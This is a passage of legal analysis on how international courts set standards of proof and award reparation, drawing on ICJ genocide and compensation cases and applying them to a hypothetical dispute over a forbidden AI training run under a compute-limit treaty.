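Four years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ did state a standard. Bosnia argued that it had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty and not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that it must be "fully convinced" that genocide took place and was attributable to the state. For the duties to prevent and punish genocide, it required a "high level of certainty" appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

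The ICJ's press release on *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) describes a result like the one State A could face. The Court was fully convinced that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but not that their acts were attributable to Serbia. It therefore rejected Bosnia's main accusation, but held that Serbia had violated its duties to prevent the genocide and to co-operate fully with the criminal tribunal.

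The Court's wording varied even within that judgment. *Separate Opinion of Judge Gaja*, written for the 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia, lists "fully convinced", "a high level of certainty" and, for complicity in genocide, "beyond any doubt" among the expressions the Court had used. If the last phrase were a real standard, hardly any claim could meet it.

The genocide cases also contain a separate rule on inferences. Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that debates about proving genocide often confuse this rule with the standard of proof. A state rarely announces that it intends to destroy a group, so a court usually has to infer the intent from a pattern of conduct. In 2007 the Court required a pattern that could only point to such an intent. In 2015 it required the intent to be the only inference that could "reasonably" be drawn, but Gaja did not regard this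 as a change. Croatia's claim and Serbia's counter-claim both failed because neither state proved the intent.

The rule on inferences could be stricter in practice than any percentage threshold, because a single reasonable alternative explanation defeats the claim. In the example case, there is a 15 per cent chance that no forbidden run took place. If the power readings also fit the training of several smaller, lawful models, a court applying this rule would probably reject the claim.

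### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held for the first time that a state had committed genocide. It kept the "fully conclusive" standard of proof, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited it to change its approach. Marko Milanovic reports in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court again matched the level of certainty it required to the seriousness of the allegation.

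The ICJ's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) took the elements of genocide one at a time. Its table of contents lists three paragraphs on whether the Rohingya are a protected group and 96 on whether Myanmar intended to destroy them. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court was "fully convinced" of the intent. The Gambia had accused Myanmar of four kinds of genocidal act, and for one of them the Court did not consider the proof conclusive.

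The Court's use of graded findings matters most for State A. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Adnan, 2026) recounts that, at the January 2026 hearings, Myanmar argued that judges who had to be fully convinced could not rely at all on the UN fact-finding mission's findings of "reasonable grounds". The Court disagreed. EJIL: Talk! reports that the Court treated the findings with some caution because of their lower standard, but judged the mission's methods to be rigorous. It gave considerable weight to reports by the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, which had worked to the criminal standard. Inspectors who report that a breach is "likely" can therefore help a claimant meet a much higher standard, if their methods are sound and other evidence supports their findings.

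Nine judges were convinced. The other six had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights, but they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could each reasonably explain the operations. The Court had made clear that genocidal intent need not be a state's only intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that the judges agreed on this but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He suggests asking whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. This test would also be useful for State B's explanations, since proof that a data centre trained several lawful models does not exclude a forbidden run elsewhere in the building.

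In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic writes that the Court approached the facts more flexibly than in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, although it kept the same standard of proof. The dissenters made this flexibility a central criticism, but Milanovic considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. An adviser could still conclude that knowing the standard of proof does not make the outcome easy to predict.

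### Whether graver charges should need stronger proof

The usual argument for a rising standard is that a mistake does more harm when the charge is grave. Wrongly declaring that a state committed genocide will damage that state for generations, far more than a wrong ruling on customs duties would. The ICJ also has no police force and depends on states to accept its jurisdiction and judgments. Martin reports that the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, warned the Court before the Myanmar judgment not to lower the threshold for genocide, because others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies.

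But clearing a guilty state also does more harm when the charge is grave. The formula for countermeasures, *L* / (*G* + *L*), shows the difficulty. Here *L* is the harm of condemning an innocent state, and *G* is what the world gains when a court correctly condemns a guilty one. If a graver charge makes both ten times larger, the threshold does not move:

10*L* / (10*G* + 10*L*) = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

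The gravity of an allegation justifies a higher standard of proof only if it adds more to the harm of a false condemnation than to the harm of a false acquittal. That may be true of genocide, because of the stigma. It is less obvious for a dangerous training run, where a false acquittal might leave a dangerous AI system in use.

A different argument is that grave wrongs are rare, so it takes more evidence to make one probable. Suppose the evidence is nine times as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the accusation had an even chance of being true beforehand, the evidence raises its probability to 90 per cent. If it had only a one in ten chance, the same evidence raises it to 50 per cent. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of an unlikely act, but the lower starting probability already creates that demand, so a court that also raised the standard of proof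 would count the same improbability twice.

English law has largely accepted this. In *Re B*, a 2008 child protection case, the House of Lords held that the civil standard is always the balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation. Lady Hale added that a serious allegation is not necessarily an unlikely one. In her example, an animal seen in Regent's Park is usually more likely to be a dog than a lion, but perhaps not if it is next to an open lion enclosure.

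A rising standard also favours states that hide evidence. Adnan argues that the rule on inferences favours respondent states, because a state accused of atrocities can nearly always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism or loss of control over its troops. The comparison with criminal law is also imperfect, because states cannot be imprisoned. Gaja regards the standard of proof as the main difference between a person's criminal responsibility for genocide and a state's responsibility, yet the 2007 judgment treated proof of intent much as a criminal court would.

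How much proof a court would require that a state had crossed an AI red line would depend largely on how the parties describe the red line. If they present a computing limit as a technical rule, like a fishing quota, a court could treat exceeding it as an ordinary breach. If the treaty calls exceeding the limit a threat to humanity, State B can argue that State A is making a charge of exceptional gravity and must prove it conclusively. Such language might help to get a ban adopted but also make it harder to enforce in court.

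### Climate science in the 2025 advisory opinion

The ICJ had to deal with many graded scientific findings in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' obligations concerning climate change. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body, in this case the General Assembly. The Court was not deciding whether a particular state had broken the law, so it did not need a standard of proof for that.

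For the science, the Court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports, which the participating states generally accepted as the best available. It set out the IPCC's findings, some with their original labels, such as "high confidence". It did not translate those labels into a legal standard or say how much confidence is enough to prove a fact. The labels do not appear in its answers to the General Assembly.

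The opinion is a weak precedent for a finding of "likely, with medium confidence", because the main scientific findings in that case were much firmer. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report states that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, and states with very high confidence that the risks grow with every increment of warming. The participants did not seriously dispute the science. When experts do disagree, the Court weighs their evidence as it would any other. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), Argentina and Uruguay presented conflicting studies of pollution in a river on their border. The Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to take due care, and held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

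Degrees of probability matter more in the climate opinion's account of what states must do. States have a duty of due diligence, meaning they must make serious efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. How much they must do depends on how probable and severe the harm is, and a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse them from acting. A graded finding can thus help define the obligation, but whether a state has met it is still a yes-or-no question.

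A computing limit is a different kind of rule, because the run either exceeded it or did not. But suppose the agreement also required State B to take precautions in proportion to the risk of private runs. A warning from inspectors that such a run was "likely" would be evidence of what precautions State B had to take, even if the run never took place.

### The example case under different standards

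Other international tribunals have chosen standards between the extremes that Bosnia and Serbia proposed. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941), about fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, the tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of serious injury. The commission that decided claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia also used that phrase. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but applies it differently from a criminal court. If a healthy person is injured in police custody, for example, the Court expects the government to explain how, since only the authorities know what happened. A tribunal could similarly expect State B to explain what happened in a data centre if State B controls all access to it.

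None of these tribunals uses percentages. In a 1982 survey by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff, American federal judges on average put clear and convincing evidence at about 75 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent. State A can learn little from the survey about judges in The Hague, but it can get a rough idea of how far apart the two standards are.

| Standard | Rough figure | State A's claim at 64% |
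|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Succeeds |
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | Fails |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 90% | Fails |
| Fully conclusive (ICJ, gravest charges) | None given, probably at least 90% | Fails |

Suppose a court decides a hundred cases like this one, and the figures are accurate in all of them. Under the first standard, more likely than not, it rules for the accusing state every time and is wrong in about 36 cases. Under the other three, it rules against the accusing state every time and is wrong in about 64. The more-likely-than-not test therefore produces the fewest mistakes. Courts that use a stricter test accept more mistakes in order to protect innocent states.

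### The conjunction problem

The table applies each standard to the claim as a whole, but courts usually apply it to each element separately. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the inspectors had reported a 70 per cent probability that the run took place and, if it did, a 70 per cent probability that it was State B's own act. Each element passes the more-likely-than-not test. Together they give:

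0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49 per cent.

A court that checked the elements one by one would hold State B responsible, even though it was slightly more likely than not that State B had committed no breach. Scholars of evidence call this the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made well known in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The problem gets worse as the number of elements grows. In the table, each probability assumes that the earlier elements are true.

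| Number of elements | All of them true, if each is 70% likely | What each needs for 50% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 71% |
| 3 | 34% | 79% |
| 4 | 24% | 84% |

In the example, State A passes the 50 per cent test by either method, because 85, 75 and 64 are all above 50. Under a 70 per cent standard, however, each element passes but the claim as a whole fails. The problem is smaller under very strict standards. A court that was 95 per cent sure of the run and 95 per cent sure that it was State B's act would still be about 90 per cent sure of both.

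Excuses can widen the gap, because State B has the burden of proving them. Suppose its plea of necessity has a 45 per cent chance of being valid. The plea fails on a more-likely-than-not test, so the court will hold State B responsible, even though the probability that it committed a wrongful act is only 0.6375 × 0.55, or about 35 per cent.

One solution is to apply the standard to the whole claim. Judges would then have to estimate how the elements depend on each other, which they seldom do explicitly. But testing each element separately makes the result depend on the treaty's wording. With two findings of 70 per cent, State A would win if the treaty listed "a forbidden run" and "conduct of the state" as separate elements, but lose on the same evidence if it listed "a forbidden run by a state" as a single element.

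American evidence scholars, including Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, have proposed that courts compare the parties' explanations and accept the more plausible one. Two findings of 70 per cent leave three possible explanations: State B carried out the run (49 per cent), somebody else did (21 per cent), or there was no run (30 per cent). State A's explanation is the most probable of the three, so State A could win if the court compared it with each of the others in turn. The proposal may well describe how judges think, but it does not remove the problem, because 51 of every hundred states held responsible on such evidence would be innocent.

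State A could reduce its difficulty by relying on a second obligation, as Britain and Bosnia did. Suppose the agreement also requires each party to prevent forbidden runs on its territory, and that, if the run was private, there is an 80 per cent chance that State B did too little to stop it. State A can argue that a government which carries out a forbidden run itself has also failed to prevent one. Gaja reasoned in the same way that a state could hardly breach its duty to prevent genocide more directly than by committing it. The probability that State B breached the duty of prevention is then:

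0.6375 + (0.2125 × 0.8) = 0.8075, or about 81 per cent.

If State A accused State B only of carrying out the forbidden run, it would fail a 75 per cent test. It would pass if it also accused State B of failing to prevent the run, but the ruling would then hold State B responsible for that failure and leave open whether State B carried out the run.

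## Claiming reparation when the harm is uncertain

Suppose a court has ruled that State B carried out the forbidden run. The adviser's 64 per cent no longer matters, because the judges now treat the breach as a fact. But they still have to decide whether the breach caused State A's injury, how large the injury was and which form of reparation fits it. They can take more account of degrees of certainty in those decisions.

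Article 31 requires full reparation only for the injury that the wrongful act caused. Under Article 34, a court can combine restitution, compensation and satisfaction. But under Article 35, State A can insist on restitution unless it is impossible or would burden State B out of all proportion to the benefit.

The best-known statement of the aim of reparation comes from a 1928 judgment on a nitrate factory at Chorzów that Poland had taken over. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must restore the situation that would, "in all probability", have existed without the illegal act. Nobody can observe that situation, so nearly every claim for reparation involves some guesswork.

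### Whether compliance would have prevented the harm

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide by failing to use the means it had, regardless of whether they would have worked. The Court would award compensation, however, only if it could conclude, "with a sufficient degree of certainty", that the genocide at Srebrenica would not have happened had Serbia complied.

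Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, but the Court found that Bosnia had not shown that using it would have been enough to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 people. Serbia therefore owed no compensation for the deaths, and the Court held that declaring Serbia's breach was appropriate satisfaction.

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had also only failed to act, by not warning British ships of mines that someone else had probably laid. But the ICJ ordered Albania to pay for all the damage it assessed, £843,947 in total. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 31 uses the case to show that a state does not normally pay less because another cause contributed to the same injury. The likely effect of compliance helps reconcile the two judgments. A warning would almost certainly have kept the ships out of the minefield, while Serbian pressure might not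 have stopped the Bosnian Serb army.

Suppose a private company in State B carried out the run, the trained system disabled hospitals in State A, and State B breached a duty to prevent such runs. If State B could have stopped the run by cutting the data centre's power, State A's position would resemble Britain's. If State B could only have threatened the company with a small fine, State A's position would be closer to Bosnia's.

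The Bosnian test is hard on victims because the claimant has to prove what an effort by the state would have achieved, and a state that made no effort leaves little evidence of that. A government that neglects its duty completely may therefore owe no reparation beyond a court's declaration that it breached the duty.

### Compensation for a lost chance

A tribunal can avoid this all-or-nothing result by treating the lost chance as the injury. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, American investors wanted to open a quarry in Nova Scotia. In 2015 a tribunal held that Canada had breached NAFTA in how it conducted the environmental review that led to the quarry's rejection. The investors asked for at least 443 million dollars, mostly for lost profits. In 2019 the tribunal refused to award lost profits because the investors had not proved that a fair review would have approved the quarry. It awarded them 7 million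 dollars for the lost opportunity to have a fair review.

A court could calculate compensation as a percentage, although the sum in that case was not a percentage of the profits. Suppose the attack on the hospitals cost State A 100 million dollars. The table shows what State B would owe for failing to prevent the run, at different probabilities that proper precautions would have stopped it. The ICJ has never put a number on "sufficient degree of certainty", so the 80 per cent threshold used here is an assumption.

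| Approach | 40% likely | 60% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | 100 million | 100 million |
| Sufficient certainty, taken as 80% | Nothing | Nothing | 100 million |
| Lost chance | 40 million | 60 million | 90 million |

The lost-chance approach gets the total right over many cases. In a hundred cases where the probability of causation is 40 per cent, the negligent states would have caused the damage in about 40, and they would pay 40 per cent of the total damage. But the payment would be wrong in every case, since each victim should have received either 100 million or nothing.

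The argument for compensating a lost chance is strongest when the claimant had a right to the chance itself. The investors in *Bilcon* were entitled to a fair review, and a businessman might have paid them for their place in it. State A would have to argue that the agreement entitled it to State B's precautions, regardless of what those precautions would have achieved. That is plausible, but a chance of avoiding an attack has no market price, and the ICJ did not compensate Bosnia for any such chance. State A can therefore use *Bilcon* to support its argument, but the case is a weak precedent for claims between states.

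### Proving the amount

Once a court accepts that the breach caused harm, it often requires less proof of the amount. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required "clear and convincing" proof both of the breach and that damage had resulted, but in its final awards of August 2009 it accepted less rigorous proof of the damage's monetary value. An accusation of serious violations in war is graver than a dispute over the value of a destroyed building, and a stricter rule might have left many victims with nothing. The Commission awarded Eritrea about 163.5 million dollars and Ethiopia about 174 million.

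The Commission noted that mass claims programmes may reduce compensation to account for weaker evidence. This is one of the few cases in international practice in which less certainty leads fairly directly to a smaller payment. The reduction reflects doubt about the losses. Reducing compensation because of doubt about the breach itself would be a different and more radical step.

States may soon have another body that focuses on losses. A treaty concluded in The Hague on 16 December 2025 provides for a commission to examine claims and set compensation for damage from Russia's aggression in Ukraine, according to the Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2026).

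### *DRC v. Uganda*

The ICJ had to decide how much Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) after its military intervention there. The Court found Uganda responsible in 2005 and left the two governments to negotiate the payment. The talks failed, and the DRC returned to the Court in 2015, according to The Conversation's *Uganda DRC reparations verdict raises questions about the price of justice*. The DRC claimed more than $11 billion, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda pay DRC $325m war compensation*. In its *Judgment of 9 February 2022*, the Court awarded $325 million, about 3 per cent of the claim.

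The link between a wrongful act and an injury has to be "sufficiently direct and certain", but the Court said that this requirement may vary with the rule broken and the kind of injury. Because Uganda had occupied the province of Ituri, it had to prove that its own failures did not cause the injuries there. Elsewhere the DRC generally had to prove its claims. Several armies and rebel groups had fought in the country at the same time, and Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* reports that the Court refused to set Uganda's share according to its supposed "influence", but also refused to excuse Uganda on the ground that there were other causes.

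On the amount, the Court held that the standard of proof is lower for reparation than for the breach, and that a lack of adequate evidence about the extent of the damage does not always rule out compensation. In exceptional cases, it may award a "global sum" within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence, taking equitable considerations into account. It awarded three such sums and rejected the claim for damage to the economy as a whole.

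| Type of damage | What the evidence showed | Award in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 to 15,000 deaths; 100,000 to 500,000 people displaced in Ituri alone; no usable count of the injured or of rape victims | 225 million |
| Property | Large-scale pillaging in Ituri, of unknown extent | 40 million |
| Natural resources | An expert's estimates for gold, diamonds, coltan, coffee and timber, plus damage to wildlife | 60 million |
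| The whole economy | No sufficiently direct and certain link, and no basis for even a rough estimate | Nothing |

The Court was stricter when the DRC should have had better records. It rejected the claim for military property because a government can be expected to know what its own army lost. It also rejected a claim for deforestation because the DRC had given it no basis for assessing the damage.

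Critics of the judgment, including some of the Court's own judges, objected that nobody can follow the calculation. Jaber, in *The International Court of Justice’s 2022 reparations judgment in DRC v. Uganda*, also notes how far the award fell below the claim. The 225 million dollars for harm to people had to cover deaths, injuries, rape, child soldiers and displacement. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would have come to only 15,000 to 22,500 dollars per death. In 2012 the same Court ordered the DRC to pay Guinea 85,000 dollars for the non-material harm to one expelled businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo.

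The comparison is a little unfair, because Diallo's case concerned one man whose story the Court knew in detail. If the Court had insisted on similar detail for every victim in the DRC, its award would have left most of them out. But it could have explained how it got from its ranges to its totals. A lawyer preparing a new claim can learn from the judgment that the Court will accept a range, but not whether it will pick a figure near the bottom, the middle or the top.

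This flexibility is limited, because the Court allows a global sum only if the evidence "leaves no doubt" that the wrongful act caused substantial injury. If State A can prove that the trained system attacked its hospitals but can only estimate its losses at between 60 and 140 million dollars, a court may well choose a figure in between. But a range of losses will not help State A if it cannot show which system carried out the attack.

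### The finding on flight MH17

A state that wins a finding of breach may receive no money for years. On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. On 12 May 2025 the Council found their claims well founded in fact and in law. ICAO described this as its first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council held that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

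The Council had not yet decided what Russia owed. It was due to consider the form of reparation in the following weeks, according to Government.nl's *ICAO Council* (2025). The Netherlands and Australia wanted it to order Russia to negotiate with them on a fixed timetable. After the Council adopted its written decision on 30 June, the two countries asked Russia directly to begin talks on the legal consequences, according to a document of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

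Russia instead appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply to what states do in armed conflict (Pezzano, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, 2026). It also objects to the Council's reliance on investigations in which the Netherlands took part. Foysal expects the Court to re-examine both the facts and the law, since the Convention allows it to reverse the Council (*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, 2025).

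Under Article 86 of the Convention, the appeal suspends the decision. On 5 November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said the decision was frozen and the appeal had reached the merits stage, the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). So although the Council has found a breach, Russia is under no enforceable order to pay or negotiate as of December 2026. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible and left compensation for a later decision.

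In the meantime, the Dutch national audit office is tracking the government's costs for a future claim, at the cabinet's request. Nieuws.nl's *Kosten MH17-ramp voor overheid vorig jaar verder opgelopen* (2026) reports a total of 220.5 million euros by the end of 2025. The largest items were the investigation and the prosecution and trial of the suspects. The government also paid to bring home the victims and support their families. A court might not accept every item, but it would have an audited figure to start from. State A's adviser should ask for a similar account on the day the inspectors' report arrives, because reconstructing the costs years later will be much harder.

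### Valuing a run that has harmed nobody yet

Many forbidden runs would produce a system that had not yet hurt anyone. State A might still have spent money because of such a run, and this is the easiest kind of injury to prove. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018), a case about Nicaraguan activities in a Costa Rican wetland, the ICJ awarded about 236,000 dollars for expenses such as monitoring the damage. It excluded the salaries of officials whom Costa Rica would have employed anyway. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims against Iraq over its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, was prepared to pay for reasonable studies of possible environmental damage even if they found none.

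Suppose State A spent 3 million dollars on extra monitoring after the run and 8 million on protecting hospital computers, of which it had already planned to spend 5 million. Insurers also raised the premiums of State A's public hospitals by 6 million dollars because of the run. The adviser can claim:

3 + (8 − 5) + 6 = 12 million dollars.

The premiums help State A's claim because they are a present cost of a future danger. State B could reply that the insurers overreacted, or that they would have raised premiums anyway as AI systems became more capable.

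The rest of the danger is much harder to claim for. If there is a 5 per cent chance that State B's system will one day cause 2 billion dollars of damage in State A, the expected loss is 100 million. Economists would regard this as a real cost, but a court would probably refuse to award it, because Article 36 covers damage and this damage may never happen. If the court did award the 100 million, State A would be compensated for a loss it never suffered in 95 out of 100 such cases, and would be 1.9 billion short in the other five.

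State A might also claim that its own AI companies had obeyed the limit and lost customers to State B's companies. A lost contract with a named customer could support such a claim. A claim for a general loss of technological leadership would probably fail for the same reasons as the DRC's claim for damage to its whole economy. State A also could not simply claim what State B gained from the run, because compensation under the Articles is based on the claimant's loss.

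Restitution suits this kind of uncertainty better than compensation. The trained system did not exist before the run, so State A could ask the court to order State B to delete it, and the judges would not have to put a price on the danger. They would still have to consider whether the burden of deletion was out of all proportion to the benefit, which could be a serious objection if State B's hospitals had come to depend on the system. Inspectors would also find it hard to confirm that no copy remained, and deletion would not remove what State B's engineers had learned.

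State A could ask the court to declare State B responsible and leave compensation for a later stage, as the ICJ did with Uganda in 2005. If new damage appeared later, State A would have to prove only its extent and that the run caused it. The court might not keep the case open indefinitely, but even if State A had to start a new one, State B would find it very hard to deny the original breach.

### Declarations of breach

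A declaration is the likely remedy when State A can prove the breach but cannot prove a financial loss or connect one to the breach. The International Law Commission describes a court's declaration as one of the most common forms of satisfaction for non-material injury. Article 37 also mentions an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret and a formal apology, though the remedy must not be disproportionate or humiliate the responsible state.

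In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ declared that British minesweeping in Albanian waters had violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania had not asked the Court to value any damage, and the Court held that the declaration was sufficient satisfaction. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, the tribunal likewise treated its public condemnation of France's breaches as appropriate satisfaction for New Zealand.

A declaration may be worth more to State A than the 12 million dollars. It would settle who broke the limit, State B's government could not dismiss it as a rival's accusation, and it might persuade other parties to restrict chip sales. It is also the most realistic remedy for State C, a party to the agreement that suffered no particular harm. Under Article 48, such a state can ask a court to hold State B responsible and order it to stop a continuing breach, but it generally cannot claim money for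 itself.

But weak evidence of the breach is a bad reason to ask for a declaration, because asking for less money does not lower the standard of proof.

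## Whether remedies could be scaled to the probability of a breach

Some lawyers and economists have proposed proportional liability, under which a claimant with weaker evidence would receive less money instead of none. If the forbidden run cost State A 100 million dollars and the judges thought it 64 per cent likely that State B committed the breach, they would order State B to pay 64 million. The Articles do not provide for proportional liability, but states could adopt it by treaty.

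### From an even split to a percentage

The American law professor John Coons made a modest version of the proposal in 1964. *Expected Value Arbitration* (Davis 2004) summarises it as a rule that a judge who finds both sides equally convincing should split the award evenly. Under the ordinary rule, the claimant would lose because it has the burden of proof. Coons's original idea would not help a court that is 64 per cent sure of a breach, because it covers only evenly balanced cases.

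Later writers replaced the even split with a percentage. Davis credits the economist Steven Shavell, among others, with exploring awards proportionate to the likelihood that the defendant caused the injury. Levmore (1990), in *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*, suggested them for certain recurring wrongs. This work was mostly about causation, as when a factory has polluted a town and nobody can tell which illnesses it caused. Abramowicz (2001), in *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts*, also considered doubt about what the defendant did. This is a bigger step because the factory at least polluted the town, while State B may have done nothing wrong.

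*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) makes a broader argument for percentages. It calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. Most of its examples are about conduct, such as the degree of recklessness that turns manslaughter into murder, but a standard of proof is bumpy too. State A receives 100 million dollars if the threshold is 60 per cent and nothing if it is 65 per cent. International courts do not say where the threshold is, so an unstated difference could decide the case. Under a proportional rule, a mistake of five percentage points would cost one side only 5 million dollars.

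*Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* replies that a case which is 60 per cent of the way to fitting a legal category generally cannot receive 60 per cent of the treatment, because in-between cases cannot be ranked, even roughly. This objection is stronger against grading conduct than against grading proof, since probabilities can be ranked. But judges would have to agree on a probability, and the fifteen judges of the ICJ could easily have fifteen different estimates. On a claim of 100 million dollars, each percentage point would change the award by a million.

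Lavie's *Stepwise Liability* suggests a way around this. The law would fix the shares in advance and attach them to the stages of a lawsuit, so a claimant might be entitled to 20 per cent of its damages after surviving an early motion to dismiss and 35 per cent after surviving a second test. No judge would have to announce a probability. But the idea depends on American procedure, in which a case passes several tests of its strength before trial. The ICJ's preliminary stage is mainly about jurisdiction, which a court can have even over a very weak claim.

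### One hundred claims under three rules

Suppose a hundred states each claim 100 million dollars on evidence like State A's, and 64 of the claims are true. The correct total is 6.4 billion dollars, but no court can tell which claims are true.

A court that applies a more-likely-than-not rule upholds all the claims and awards 10 billion, of which 3.6 billion goes to claimants who are owed nothing. A court with a stricter standard, such as 75 per cent, rejects them all and leaves 6.4 billion unpaid. With proportional awards, every claimant receives 64 million. The total is right, but every single award is wrong. The 64 true claims are each 36 million short, and the 36 false ones each bring in 64 million too much:

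(64 × 36 million) + (36 × 64 million) = 4.608 billion, or about 4.6 billion dollars.

| | More likely than not | Strict standard | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total awarded | 10 billion | Nothing | 6.4 billion |
| Paid on false claims | 3.6 billion | Nothing | 2.3 billion |
| Unpaid on true claims | Nothing | 6.4 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Sum of the errors | 3.6 billion | 6.4 billion | 4.6 billion |
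| Largest error in one case | 100 million | 100 million | 64 million |

Kaye, in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, a 1982 article, compared such rules using statistical decision theory. Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, credits him with first showing that, when there are only two possible versions of the facts, the more-likely-than-not rule produces the smallest expected error. The reason takes a line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true and *a* the share of the damages that the court awards. If the claim is true, the claimant is short by 1 − *a*. If it is false, the defendant overpays by *a*. The expected error, as a share of the damages, is therefore:

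*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *p* + *a*(1 − 2*p*)

When *p* is above one half, 1 − 2*p* is negative, so the error falls as the award rises, up to full compensation. When *p* is below one half, the error is smallest if the court awards nothing. By this measure, a partial award does as well as any other only when *p* is exactly one half, where Coons would split the money and every award produces the same error.

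The result depends on treating one error of 100 million dollars as no worse than a hundred errors of 1 million. A government might disagree, because a small state could absorb a modest loss but not a huge one. If an error twice as large counts as four times as bad, proportional awards do best, and their weighted total error is 36 per cent below that of the more-likely-than-not rule.

The choice depends on which errors the parties want to avoid. In this example, every error falls on innocent states under the more-likely-than-not rule and on victims under the strict standard. Proportional awards add up to the correct total and divide the errors evenly between the two groups, which is attractive if nobody can say which group deserves more protection.

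### Whether a correct total is enough

A correct total is most valuable when one defendant faces all the claims. Pelled imagines a power plant whose pollution caused 40 of a hundred cancers among its neighbours, with no way of telling which. If the plant pays each neighbour 40 per cent of the harm, it pays the correct total, although 60 neighbours it did not harm share the money. Proportional awards would work in the same way if State B were the defendant in all hundred cases. But if the claims are against a hundred different states, 36 innocent states each pay 64 million dollars, and they are not compensated by the fact that the other 64 each pay 36 million too little.

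Pelled considers this from the standpoint of corrective justice, the theory that private law exists to put right a wrong between two particular parties. On that view, the court may not offset an injustice to one defendant against an injustice to another claimant. State B either wrongfully caused State A a loss or did not, and it would not owe 64 million in either case.

Supporters of proportional liability can answer that the ordinary rule also makes innocent defendants pay, and in full. That is true, but a court that awards 100 million is trying to describe what happened and may have succeeded, while a court that awards 64 million knows the amount is wrong. A lawyer who sees a judgment as a statement of the parties' rights will find this difference decisive, but an economist who sees it mainly as a way to influence future conduct may not.

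### Deterring a state that knows what it did

The economic case for proportional liability is strongest when nobody knows the truth. In Pelled's example, a doctor diagnoses a cancer late, and a prompt diagnosis would have given the patient a 30 per cent chance of survival. A doctor who often makes this mistake would never pay under a more-likely-than-not rule, but would pay for about as much harm as the mistakes cause under a proportional rule. The same reasoning supports compensating State A for a lost chance if State B neglected to prevent a private run.

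State B's own run is different, because its government knows whether it ordered the run. Pelled finds that in such cases proportional liability leads to less compliance than the more-likely-than-not rule, and gives the example of a driver. The speed limit is 60 miles per hour, and the court's measurement may be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the driver's risk of paying rises from zero at 50 to certainty at 70. Under a proportional rule, the expected payment rises from nothing at 40 to the full amount at 80. Each extra mile per hour therefore costs the driver about half as much under the proportional rule, so the driver has less reason to slow down.

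This weaker incentive is welcome if people would otherwise be too cautious, as when doctors order needless tests to protect themselves. Pelled expects too little caution when evidence is scarce, as it probably would be for a hidden training run.

But Pelled compares against a rule that many international courts do not use. If a court requires far stronger proof, a state that can always keep the probability of a breach, judged on the evidence, at 64 per cent will never pay. Lavie makes the same point about a wrongdoer for whom that probability is always about 40 per cent under the ordinary civil rule. With proportional awards, State B would owe 64 million dollars for each hidden run. This would deter any run worth less than that to State B, provided that it would have owed nothing had it complied. If inspectors would suspect State B just as strongly whether or not it obeyed the limit, obeying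 would save it no money.

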